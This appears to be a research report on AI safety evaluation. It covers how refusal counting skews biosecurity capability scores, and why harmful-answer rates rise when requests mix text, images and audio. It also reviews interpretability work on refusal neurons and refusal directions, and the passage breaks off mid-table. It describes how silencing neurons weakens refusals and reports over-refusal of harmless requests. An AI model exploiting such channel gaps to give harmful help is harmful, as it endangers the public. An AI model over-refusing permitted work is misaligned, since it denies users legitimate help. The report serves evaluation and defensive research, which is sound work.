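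Newer tests continue the move towards data and whole research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, lists the same four prediction tests. It also lists a virology test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", where the Astra card used "Multimodal" instead of "Multi-select". The new name describes how the model answers, so it is unclear whether the questions still include images.

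*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of GPT-6.2, which was released in November. In the first, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results. In the second, it invents methods for predicting things like protein stability, and in the third, it runs a simulated laboratory workflow. A simulated laboratory can report its results as text or data, but a real one would also produce visual results. Images may deserve more attention in the next round of tests, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among those models' improvements.

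### Speech, in 2024 and since

OpenAI once reported more about speech than it does now. For its GPT-4o system card in August 2024, it converted existing text tests to audio with a speech synthesiser, played them to the model and scored the words of its replies. It acknowledged that equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and that synthetic speech lacks the background noise and overlapping voices of real use.

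The same card rated the model's persuasion risk separately for text and voice. Text marginally reached the medium level, while voice stayed at low. OpenAI treated persuasion as a potential source of severe harm at the time, but has since dropped it from its Preparedness Framework.

GPT-Live can pass work to Astra, so people can now speak to a system in which Astra does the harder reasoning. OpenAI's biology results for Astra include no spoken test. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests of GPT-Live on the grounds that the voice models are weaker than a text model, but that reason doesn't cover a conversation in which Astra works in the background.

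### How refusals change the scores

A refused question has no obvious score. An evaluator can count it as wrong, leave it out or count it as right. Let a be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and r the share it refuses, so that a + r can't exceed 1. The three methods then give:

a ≤ a / (1 − r) ≤ a + r

Refused questions all count as wrong in the first value and as correct in the last. The middle value, the refusal-adjusted score, is the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, on the assumption that it would have done equally well on the rest.

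OpenAI calls the last value, a + r, "refusal-adjusted" and describes it as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio uses the middle value for its Astra results and calls it "refusal-corrected". These similar terms refer to different values, and both appear in the same system card.

The way refusals are counted changes the score on TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that scientists wrote out from their own experience. Astra scored 48.44% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.46% with refusals counted as right, so it refused about 15% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 57.0% (48.44 / 84.98). Mistaking 63.46% for that accuracy would lead a reader to calculate a refusal rate of about 24%.

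The same calculation works for all four of OpenAI's High-level tests. The refusal rates and refusal-adjusted scores below, all percentages, follow from OpenAI's figures, assuming OpenAI marked every refusal as wrong in the original score.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refused | Refusal-adjusted score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8 | 63.1 | 7.3 | 60.2 | 31 |
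| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 41.4 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 43.1 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.4 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

The method changes the conclusion for only one of the four tests, the one on tacit knowledge. This test asks about things people learn by doing the work, and Astra refused or only partly answered 16 of its 60 questions. Whether Astra passes the threshold depends entirely on those 16.

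Refusals also explain some apparent gains between models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, so counting refusals as correct raised its reported scores. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training rather than greater ability.

Helpful-only models are meant to answer everything, but the earlier helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic used for several of its tests still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Removing refusals also doesn't always raise scores. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 at predicting the effect of changes to a human protein, and the released version scored 0.40, though the difference may be due to chance.

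A model's refusal rate can change sharply while the underlying model stays the same. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the safeguard classifiers switched off rarely refused a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The updated version would have scored zero if refusals counted as wrong answers, although SecureBio says the variants it tested shared one underlying checkpoint.

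### What unequal refusals would do to a comparison of channels

Suppose each item in a test has a text version and an image version, and a model can solve 60% of the items in either format. It refuses 5% of the text versions and 25% of the image versions, and is equally likely to refuse items it could solve and items it couldn't. The true capability gap between the channels is zero, but the measured gap depends on how the evaluation treats refusals.

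| Refused items | Text score | Image score | Apparent channel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Left out | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Counted as right | 62 | 70 | −8 |

The model seems bad at images if refusals are counted as wrong, but better at images than at text if they are counted as right. OpenAI's upper bound is a cautious choice for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, but it isn't suitable for comparing channels, because more refusals raise a channel's score.

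Leaving out the refusals gives the correct result here only because they are spread evenly across images the model would have got right and wrong. If it had refused only images it would have got wrong, it would have solved 60 of the 75 it answered and scored 80%. Reflection notes that when refusals on its World-Class Biology questions are left out, the scores may cover different questions for each model. Scores for two channels may also cover different questions when refusals are left out.

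Without further information, an evaluator can only give a range. In this example, the true text score lies between 57% and 62%, and the true image score between 45% and 70%. The text score could therefore be anywhere from 13 points lower to 17 points higher than the image score. This range narrows only if the model refuses less. OpenAI detects refusals with automated probes, which would need to work equally well on typed and image questions. A probe that missed some refusals of image questions would record them as failures to solve the task.

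The published scores are not enough to calculate the size of this distortion for the VCT. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, but OpenAI gives no separate rate for questions with images. If all the refusals were in one part of the test, they would lower that part's score by more than 7 points. OpenAI runs a separate test with disallowed requests that combine text and images, but it measures whether the responses are safe, not whether the model can do the task.

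### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document the modality (such as text or images) and format of a model's inputs and outputs. Documenting that a model accepts images does not test what it can do with them. The Act also lists modalities among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output.

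The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer. Under its safety chapter, developers should minimise the risk of underestimating a model and match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse it. The chapter lists computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as example methods, but not input channels.

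California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish which kinds of output a new model supports. Output types are less relevant here, since a model that produces only text may still accept images and files. For example, Anthropic describes Claude as producing only text, but tests it on virology questions with images.

The Code's requirement to match what likely misusers could do is probably the strongest basis for asking developers to cover more channels. Attaching a photo takes less skill than fine-tuning a model or building a scaffold, both of which the Code already mentions. If a model accepts photos, a developer that tests it only with typed questions would have trouble arguing that it had met this requirement, unless it could show that photos add nothing to what a misuser could do.

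## Does a model refuse the same request in every channel?

Models often don't refuse the same request in every channel. A model can give few harmful answers when requests arrive in a single channel, and many more when the same requests mix text, pictures and sound. Of the requests it understood, Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 3.87% of those in a single channel and 28.76% of those that combined sound with pictures or video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose much less, from 7.25% to 11.28%. These requests concerned general harms such as fraud and hate speech, not weapons development. OpenAI and Google publish some safety results for images, but not in a form that allows a comparison with text.

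### The same 972 requests in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted each of 972 harmful requests from five existing safety benchmarks into 24 forms, producing 23,328 test items. It tested these on seven open-weight models and four of Google's Gemini models, all of which accept text, images, video and audio.

Four of the forms use a single channel: text, image, video or audio. Eight more combine text with one other channel, and the remaining twelve combine text with audio and either an image or a video. The requests are not worded to defeat a model's safeguards, so the test measures how a model treats an ordinary harmful request when only its form changes.

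Comparing refusals across channels is only fair if the request keeps its meaning in each one. For speech and for pictures of written words, Pan and colleagues used software to transcribe the words and corrected every mismatch. Generated scenes were harder to check. Each one was compared with the original request using Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and had to pass both checks. In the first round, 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos passed. Pan and colleagues then regenerated the failures, and three people settled the 96 cases still in dispute.

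A scene that passes this check shows the right subject, but unlike speech, it can't convey the exact wording. About a quarter of the failures came from overly ambiguous pictures of abstract ideas. The forms with generated scenes are therefore less closely matched pairs than the others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's role as a checker may also have improved its own test results. It had recognised the content of every scene that passed without human review, and it later showed the smallest rise in harmful answers of the four Gemini models. The checking probably explains only a little of its lead, because Pan and colleagues counted only the requests that each model understood.

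To find out what a model had understood, researchers asked it a separate, harmless question about what it could see or hear. Five language models compared its description with the original request. The same five judged whether the tested model's response to that request was harmful and whether it was a refusal, and people reviewed the three-to-two votes.

### Harmful answers by channel

The table gives the percentage of understood requests that received a harmful answer. The first three columns of figures are averages over the forms in each group. The last is the rate in the form, out of 24, where the model had the lowest overall safety score.

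| Model | One channel | Text plus one other | Text, sound, and picture or video | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25 | 9.34 | 11.28 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.83 | 19.76 | 27.54 | 28.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.87 | 20.53 | 28.76 | 36.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.92 | 25.63 | 36.78 | 50.83 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.23 | 21.45 | 24.18 | 36.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.43 | 28.76 | 33.54 | 42.37 |
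| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.87 | 33.52 | 37.89 | 44.83 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.06 | 36.84 | 36.57 | 53.17 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.74 | 36.45 | 46.32 | 56.72 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.63 | 47.28 | 60.17 | 73.26 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.34 | 57.82 | 64.91 | 67.84 |

A model's single-channel results are poor predictors of its results with other forms of input. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro look equally safe in the first column, but Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when sound and pictures were combined. VITA-1.5 has the second-lowest single-channel rate of harmful answers among the 11 models, but its rate exceeds 50% in the input form it handles worst. Unified-IO2's rate varies least across input forms because it is high in all of them.

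The last column matters most if a user can choose the form of a request, because it shows each model's weakest result across 24 forms. Seven of the 11 models were weakest when a request combined text, sound and visual material, and the other four when it combined text with either sound or visual material. Each figure is based on up to 972 requests, so chance could shift it by only about three percentage points either way. Selecting the weakest result therefore exaggerates a model's weakness only slightly.

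Some of the figures for the newer Gemini models are inconsistent. Pan and colleagues combine each model's harmful-answer and refusal rates into a safety score between 0 and 1. For Gemini 3 Pro with sound and visual material, their formula gives 0.64, but they report 0.75. Averaging over twelve forms can't produce a difference that large. If the reported score and the refusal rate are both right, the harmful-answer rate would be about 15% instead of 27.54%. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash gives about 24% instead of 28.76%. Both would still be well above the single-channel rates, so combining sound and visual material still seems to increase harmful answers, though the size of the increase for Gemini 3 Pro is uncertain.

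The judging also adds some noise. When three people labelled a sample of 500 responses, the five models' verdict on harmfulness matched theirs 89.6% of the time. An error rate of about 10% makes the difference between 3.87% and 6.83% close to meaningless, but it can't easily explain a rise of 25 points unless the judges made most of their mistakes on the combined requests.

### More refusals and more harmful answers at once

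A model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing, by misjudging the request, answering a harmless version of it or giving general advice. A fall in harmful answers therefore doesn't imply a rise in refusals, and in this test the two often didn't occur together.

Gemini 3 Pro refused 57.42% of the requests it understood when text came with one other channel, and 63.52% when text came with both sound and visual material. Its rate of harmful answers also rose, from 19.76% to 27.54%. If no response counted as both a refusal and harmful, the share that was neither fell from about 23% to 9%. Refusals and harmful answers both rose in seven of the 11 models.

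Refusal rates alone would have made these seven models look safer with the more complex inputs. Part of the explanation may be that each rate excludes requests the model didn't understand, and models understood different requests in different forms. Whatever the cause, evaluators need to look at the harmful-answer rate as well as the refusal rate.

### Spoken requests

The single-channel averages combine typed text, pictures, video and speech, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from speech. Pan and colleagues give separate results for several forms of input for one model, MiniCPM-o 2.6. They chose it for further experiments because it was already unsafe, so it is an extreme case. The results are percentages of the requests the model understood.

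| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 15.62 | 66.52 |
| Speech with typed text | 49.75 | 38.71 |
| Picture of words with typed text | 62.32 | 28.29 |
| Picture of words and speech, with typed text | 61.30 | 18.02 |

Harmful answers were about three times as common with speech and typed text as with typed text alone. It would be natural to blame the speech, but the single-channel average suggests otherwise. MiniCPM-o averaged 17.63% over the four single channels, and its rate for typed text was 15.62%. The other three must therefore have averaged

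(4 × 17.63 − 15.62) / 3 ≈ 18.3%

Taken together, requests made entirely in speech, pictures or video drew harmful answers only slightly more often than typed requests, though the rate for speech alone could be higher than the combined 18.3%. Most of the increase came with mixed inputs. Mixed inputs also caused the strangest failures of competence in Sun and colleagues' tests, where one model could solve problems that were fully typed or fully in a picture but not problems split between the two.

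Evaluators who test only with recordings played alone may therefore miss the larger problem, because voice products that accept files and typed messages during a conversation routinely receive mixed inputs. But the result comes from one weak model tested with synthetic speech, so current voice assistants may not show the same pattern.

### Recognising danger in a picture or a sound

Before a model can refuse a request because it is dangerous, it has to notice the danger. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. Each of its 1,196 scenarios combines an image, a sound clip and a typed remark, and the model must say whether the situation is safe or unsafe. The safe and unsafe versions differ in only one or two details, and no single element is supposed to be enough to determine the answer.

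The best models were right about 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 64.4%, did well on physical harm, where it correctly classified 78.6% of the safe scenarios and 80.6% of the unsafe ones. On illegal activity it correctly classified 73.3% of the unsafe scenarios but only 32.6% of the safe ones. It called the other 67.4% of the safe scenarios unsafe, so it barely distinguished the two kinds. A test with only unsafe scenarios would not have shown this, because the model would have scored 73.3%.

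Luong and colleagues then replaced the images with written descriptions, and accuracy rose significantly in the models they tried. Replacing the sounds with descriptions made less difference. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models, but made the smaller Qwen model and InternOmni worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and several other models did substantially better with everything in text than with the original images and sounds.

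Luong and colleagues conclude that models struggle to extract the relevant cues from images. That is probably right, but their design exaggerates the effect. The descriptions were the instructions given to an image generator to make the pictures, so they state the details that decide the answer and leave out most of the clutter.

The benchmark also doesn't measure refusal. A model could classify a scene correctly and still help with a harmful request about it, or misclassify the scene and refuse for some other reason. The benchmark does suggest a plausible reason why a model might respond differently when the same request is made as a picture. The model may identify what is being asked but fail to detect what makes it dangerous.

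### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI tests its models on disallowed requests that include images and measures the share of responses that a grader classifies as safe. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their predecessors overall and significantly better on erotic content.

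These results show whether image safety changes from one model to the next, but not how it compares with text safety. OpenAI's main safety benchmark uses different conversations, which the company selected from cases that earlier models handled badly, so a lower score on either test could mean that its requests were harder.

Google's model cards have separate lines for text and image safety. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), text safety is slightly worse than in Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a change of +1.17 percentage points, and image safety is unchanged. The plus sign is easy to misread because Google describes the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", but both lines are marked "Lower is better".

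Other cards confirm that a positive change means worse safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports a change of +5.4 points in the multilingual test and says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports changes of −1.35 for text and −5.45 for other languages, and claims better safety. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) uses green and red to mark improvements and regressions. It reports +0.10% for text, with the comment "non-egregious", and −0.33% for images. By the convention of the later cards, text got marginally worse and images marginally better.

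Changes this small mean little. Google says its manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Larger changes also happen, and they can differ between channels, which a single combined figure would hide. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an AiNews article, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text safety and 9.6% worse on image safety in Google's own tests.

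All these figures are changes from an earlier model, and Google doesn't give the starting levels. The cards could report the same figures even if violations were ten times as common on image requests as on text requests. Adding up the changes over several models doesn't help either, because Google revises the tests between cards and warns that the results aren't directly comparable.

Audio and video are a bigger omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash accept both, but the safety tables in their model cards cover only text and images. Google says the tables show a selection of its internal tests, so it may well have run others. But the published results exclude the combinations of audio and visual input for which Pan and colleagues found the highest rates of harmful answers in most models.

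Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists only one card for the Gemini 4 family. That card covers Gemini 4 Argon and was updated on 13 October 2026.

### Biological, chemical and cyber requests

None of the tests above puts the same biological, chemical or cyberattack request to a model in several channels and reports the results separately. The closest match in Omni-SafetyBench is its 54 requests for malware, less than 6% of the total. The rest concern illegal activity (204), economic harm (142), hate speech (139), physical harm (124), fraud (110), sexual content (106) and privacy (93). A rate near 28% on the malware requests alone would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

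In one of OpenAI's tests of refusals in biology, attacker models wrote prompts intended to get past GPT models' refusals. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biological prompts and 98.2% of the severe ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and 10.3%. OpenAI points out that choosing prompts because they worked on earlier models makes those models look worse. The card doesn't split these rates by input channel.

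Refusal rates for requests about biological weapons might differ less between channels than in the general results, because developers put more effort into refusals about biological weapons than about fraud. The large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is some evidence that targeted training works. But if a developer concentrates that training on typed prompts, the typed refusal rate would rise far more than the others, which would widen the difference.

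Whether a model refuses the same request in every channel matters more as models approach capability thresholds. In Google's tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, some experts obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of two scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Google judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, partly because experts had to steer it to get certain details. The model card gives no refusal rates for such requests in any channel.

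### Misunderstanding that looks like safety

A model that can't understand a request will rarely give a dangerous answer to it. This is the main reason to distrust safety scores that include requests the model didn't understand, especially in the channels where models are weakest.

Suppose a model is given 100 typed requests, understands them all, and gives harmful answers to 10. When the same requests arrive as pictures, it understands only 40 and gives harmful answers to 10 of those. Among the requests it understood, the rate of harmful answers is 10% for text and 25% for pictures. The model still seems equally safe in both channels if judged by its overall rate, which is 10% in each.

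The overall rate shows what users can get from the model today. The rate among requests the model understood is a better guide to what they could get from a later version that reads pictures well, if its refusals don't improve. The two rates should be close for leading models, which now read pictures of text almost perfectly.

Pan and colleagues report only the second kind, so a model can't look safer in their results just because it misunderstood a request. But the set of understood requests differs between forms, and the simplest or most blatant requests may be the easiest to recognise in a picture. A model might also decline to describe a disturbing image. If the judges counted that as a failure to understand, the cautious response would be excluded and the model would look less safe than it is.

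The developers' tests have the opposite weakness. OpenAI's image score counts safe responses, including harmless ones from a model that misread the image. A higher score could mean that the model refuses more reliably or, less plausibly for a stronger model, that it reads images less accurately.

The judges in Omni-SafetyBench checked whether a response contained harmful content, not whether it would have worked. This hardly matters for hate speech, but when a request requires technical accuracy, the rate of harmful answers is only an upper limit on the rate of dangerous help.

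### How much do safeguard classifiers change?

Developers can fairly reply that these tests cover only the models, while the products people use have additional safeguards. OpenAI runs its content safety and jailbreak tests without the safeguard classifiers that protect its products. In those products, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity topics and passes the conversations it flags to a second model, which blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. Google also adds safeguards to Gemini 3.7 Flash against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse.

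The input channel probably matters least for classifiers that examine the model's answer. A model like Astra may receive a photo, but it usually answers in text, so the classifier's task is much the same whatever form the question took, though it may still need the photo to interpret the answer. In OpenAI's monitoring system, the second stage examines a conversation only if the first stage flags it, and whether that happens could depend on the channel. OpenAI tests the whole system with examples from real use, from its investigators and from synthetic data, but doesn't say how many came from each channel.

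Screening also shrinks the difference between channels without removing it. If classifiers stopped 90% of harmful answers regardless of form, Gemini 3 Flash's rates of 3.87% and 28.76% would fall to about 0.4% and 2.9%, and combined inputs would still be about seven times as likely to produce a harmful answer. If the classifiers stopped only 70% of harmful answers to combined inputs but still 90% of the others, the rate for combined inputs would be 8.6%, about 22 times the other rate.

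SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using a set of biological requests called BioTIER. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. These figures include "soft" refusals, where a response doesn't really answer the question. Including them is sensible for measuring protection, but in a version of the test with images, a response could count as a refusal because the model misread the picture. OpenAI doesn't report the BioTIER results by channel.

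The missing classifiers do not invalidate all of Pan and colleagues' results. They tested the Gemini models through Google's programming interface, so those results already reflect any screening that Google applied there. Most of their requests also fall outside the areas that OpenAI's misuse monitors cover. Seven of the 11 models have downloadable weights, so anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the classifiers.

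## Why does safety training carry over unevenly between channels?

Refusal training seems to give a model one main way of refusing, and harmful words trigger it much more reliably than harmful pictures. Researchers have made models refuse many more harmful images by strengthening an internal signal derived only from typed requests. Retraining on other channels also helps, but it works least well on combined inputs and can make a model refuse most harmless requests that look sensitive. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized open-weight models, because outsiders can't examine the internals of the leading models.

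### Learning to refuse from examples

Developers often teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable response, and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. For a request x with target response y, training minimises

−log p(y | x)

averaged over the examples, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. As Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), the model takes on the refusal boundary and the failures of its examples. If every harmful x is typed, training never directly rewards refusing a picture. The model will refuse one only if the picture produces internal activity similar enough to that of a typed request.

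Most safety training examples are typed, partly because harmful picture data is much harder to collect, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Multimodal models therefore tend to inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, with little safety training on pictures.

The clearest test of this explanation varied the form of the answer instead of the input channel. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the same picture and harmful question but asked for either a written answer or a box drawn around part of the picture. In a test of direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B originally refused 78.0% of the requests for written answers and 9.7% of the requests for boxes. These rates were 86.5% and 1.8% after refusal training with written answers only, and 95.6%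 and 94.2% after training with boxes only.

Refusals learned in the familiar form did not carry over to the unfamiliar one, but those learned in the unfamiliar form appeared in both. The first version had 20 refusal examples and the second had 100, which may explain some of the difference. But 20 were enough to raise refusals of written answers, so quantity probably isn't the whole explanation.

### What the attention figures measure

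*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose text is harmful only when combined with a picture. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture.

To find out why safety training carries over unevenly, Xiao and colleagues examined attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it computes the next step. The researchers first located the "refusal layers", where adding a refusal signal had an especially large effect. They then identified harmful words by matching them against a list, and harmful parts of pictures with a tool that translates the model's image vectors into words. At the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.23% of the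 attention to text, while harmful picture content received 2.98% of the attention to the image.

These percentages have different denominators. Suppose that one word in ten of a typed request is harmful, and that a dangerous object fills one hundredth of a picture. Evenly spread attention would then give the harmful words 10% and the object 1%. The measured figures would be about 1.6 and 3 times those shares, so relative to its size, the object would be getting more of the model's attention than the harmful words. Without knowing how much of each input is harmful, readers can't tell from the two percentages which harmful content the model neglected.

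The comparison is also correlational. The model had refused all of the text cases but none of the picture cases, so the two groups differed in outcome as well as in channel. Pictures that the model had refused would have made a better comparison.

Inattention can't explain most of the failures. Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 37% ignored the dangerous element, while the other 63% responded to it without recognising what it implied. In one case the model correctly identified a firearm and still gave advice about modifying it. Yousaf and colleagues added an instruction telling LLaVA-CoT that the input was harmful and that it should refuse. This reduced harmful answers from 55.6% to 0% when the harmful content was typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it was in a picture. The two conditions differ in more than the channel, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't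 use its multimodal reasoning mode without a picture, but a failure to notice the harm can't fully explain why the model still complied after the warning.

Xiao and colleagues' other experiments come closer to showing cause. They paired each of 300 harmful pictures with two typed prompts, one openly harmful and one harmlessly phrased. The model's internal activity represented both prompts as similar in meaning, but showed a much stronger tendency to refuse the openly harmful one. Since both prompts in a pair came with the same picture, this difference must have come from the wording.

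They also took the average difference in the model's activity between typed requests it refused and picture requests it didn't, and added it to the model's activity on the picture requests, which increased refusals. With a refined version of this signal, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses fell from 34.1% to 1.5% on one benchmark, which had supplied some of the training examples, and from 46.7% to 19.8% on another. On the second benchmark, the share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything.

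This shows that a missing signal contributes to the failures, but not that low attention causes the signal to be missing. Adding the signal also increased attention to the harmful parts of pictures, so low attention could instead result from the missing signal. A direct test would increase that attention alone and measure whether refusals rose.

### A search for safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the individual components that produce refusals in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes at a particular layer. They searched in three steps:

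- They compared activity on harmful requests that the model refused with activity on safe requests that it answered. This narrowed roughly a million neurons down to about 2,000 candidates.
- They set each leading candidate to its average value on safe requests, as if the input had seemed safe, and measured how much less likely the model became to begin a refusal. A candidate counted only if its effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons.
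- They silenced the confirmed neurons and searched twice more, because backup neurons can take over when others stop working. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

For typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on similar requests and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. In a few models, the effect was mostly on stock refusal phrases and much less on the decision to refuse.

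The same search, using harmful pictures and a neutral typed question, found between zero and nine neurons per model. Silencing them lowered refusals on similar pictures by up to 40 points but had little consistent effect on pictures from other sources. No neurons passed the test in GLM-4.1V or Gemma 4 31B. GLM-4.1V hardly ever refused the pictures, so there was little refusal behavior to trace, but Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of them.

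Li and colleagues don't count the neurons that belong to both the text and visual sets, but the overlap can't exceed nine in any model, because no model had more than nine visual neurons. The sets overlap more in function, since the text neurons also help models refuse harmful pictures. When the typed question was neutral and only the picture was harmful, silencing the text neurons lowered refusals by an average of 20 points. Silencing the visual neurons produced changes ranging from −7 to +24 points.

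Li and colleagues conclude that safety for pictures is spread widely through the model. They support this with a second analysis, which removed whole patterns of activity from Qwen2.5-VL. Removing five text patterns lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. For pictures, the drop grew from 33 points with five patterns to 53 with 50. The picture result fits their conclusion. The text result is weaker evidence that a few patterns hold most of the refusal mechanism, because removing those patterns had little effect, whereas silencing 105 neurons in the same model had lowered refusals by 21 points.

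### Eight image conditions and over-refusal

Li and colleagues tested 472 harmful requests under eight image conditions to separate the effect of the picture from that of the typed words. The conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photo, a harmful picture, and an image of the harmful request in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. They paired each condition with three kinds of typed text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless request, or a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

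| Model | Harmful request, no image | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, image of harmful words | Harmless request, ordinary photo | Harmless request, image of harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 17.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 8.8 | 54.5 |
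| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 7.3 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 11.7 |

All ten models refused more often when an image contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. The models can read the words, which seem to trigger the refusals they learned from text. A scene is also more ambiguous than a sentence, so the models may have refused scenes less often partly because they interpreted some as harmless. The refusal rates in the first column are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

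The last column shows over-refusal rates of 10% to 60% when the typed request was harmless but the attached image spelled out a harmful one. Li and colleagues did not test harmless requests rendered as images, so these rates don't show how often models refuse them.

The models also refused 2% to 37% of harmless requests that came with an ordinary, unrelated photo, so the harmful words don't explain all of this over-refusal. They added nothing to that rate for the two Qwen3.5 models but almost 46 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-32B. One could also argue that a model should be wary of a user who attaches a harmful request, even if the typed question is innocent.

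### Reusing the text refusal direction

A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that becomes stronger when the model is about to refuse. To find it at a given layer, researchers average the activity over typed requests that the model refused and subtract the average over requests that it answered:

d = mean activity (refused) − mean activity (answered)

How far the model's activity on a new input points along the direction d indicates how likely the model is to refuse that input. Researchers can also make refusal more likely by adding more of d to the activity.

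D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a direction in models' internal activity, found entirely from text, would work on images. At most layers, pushing the activity along this direction made models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones, but they also refused many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. This happened because images produced activity pointing towards refusal, whatever they showed.

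They corrected this by measuring the model's average activity on plain, randomly coloured images and subtracting it from the activity on each real image. The remainder reflected the image's content more than the fact that it was an image. They then strengthened the refusal signal only when this remainder already pointed towards refusal, and limited how much they strengthened it. The method needed no harmful images or retraining. When they asked five models to describe pictures, the refusal rates (in percent) changed as follows.

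| Model | Harmful images, before | Harmful images, after | Safe images, before | Safe images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
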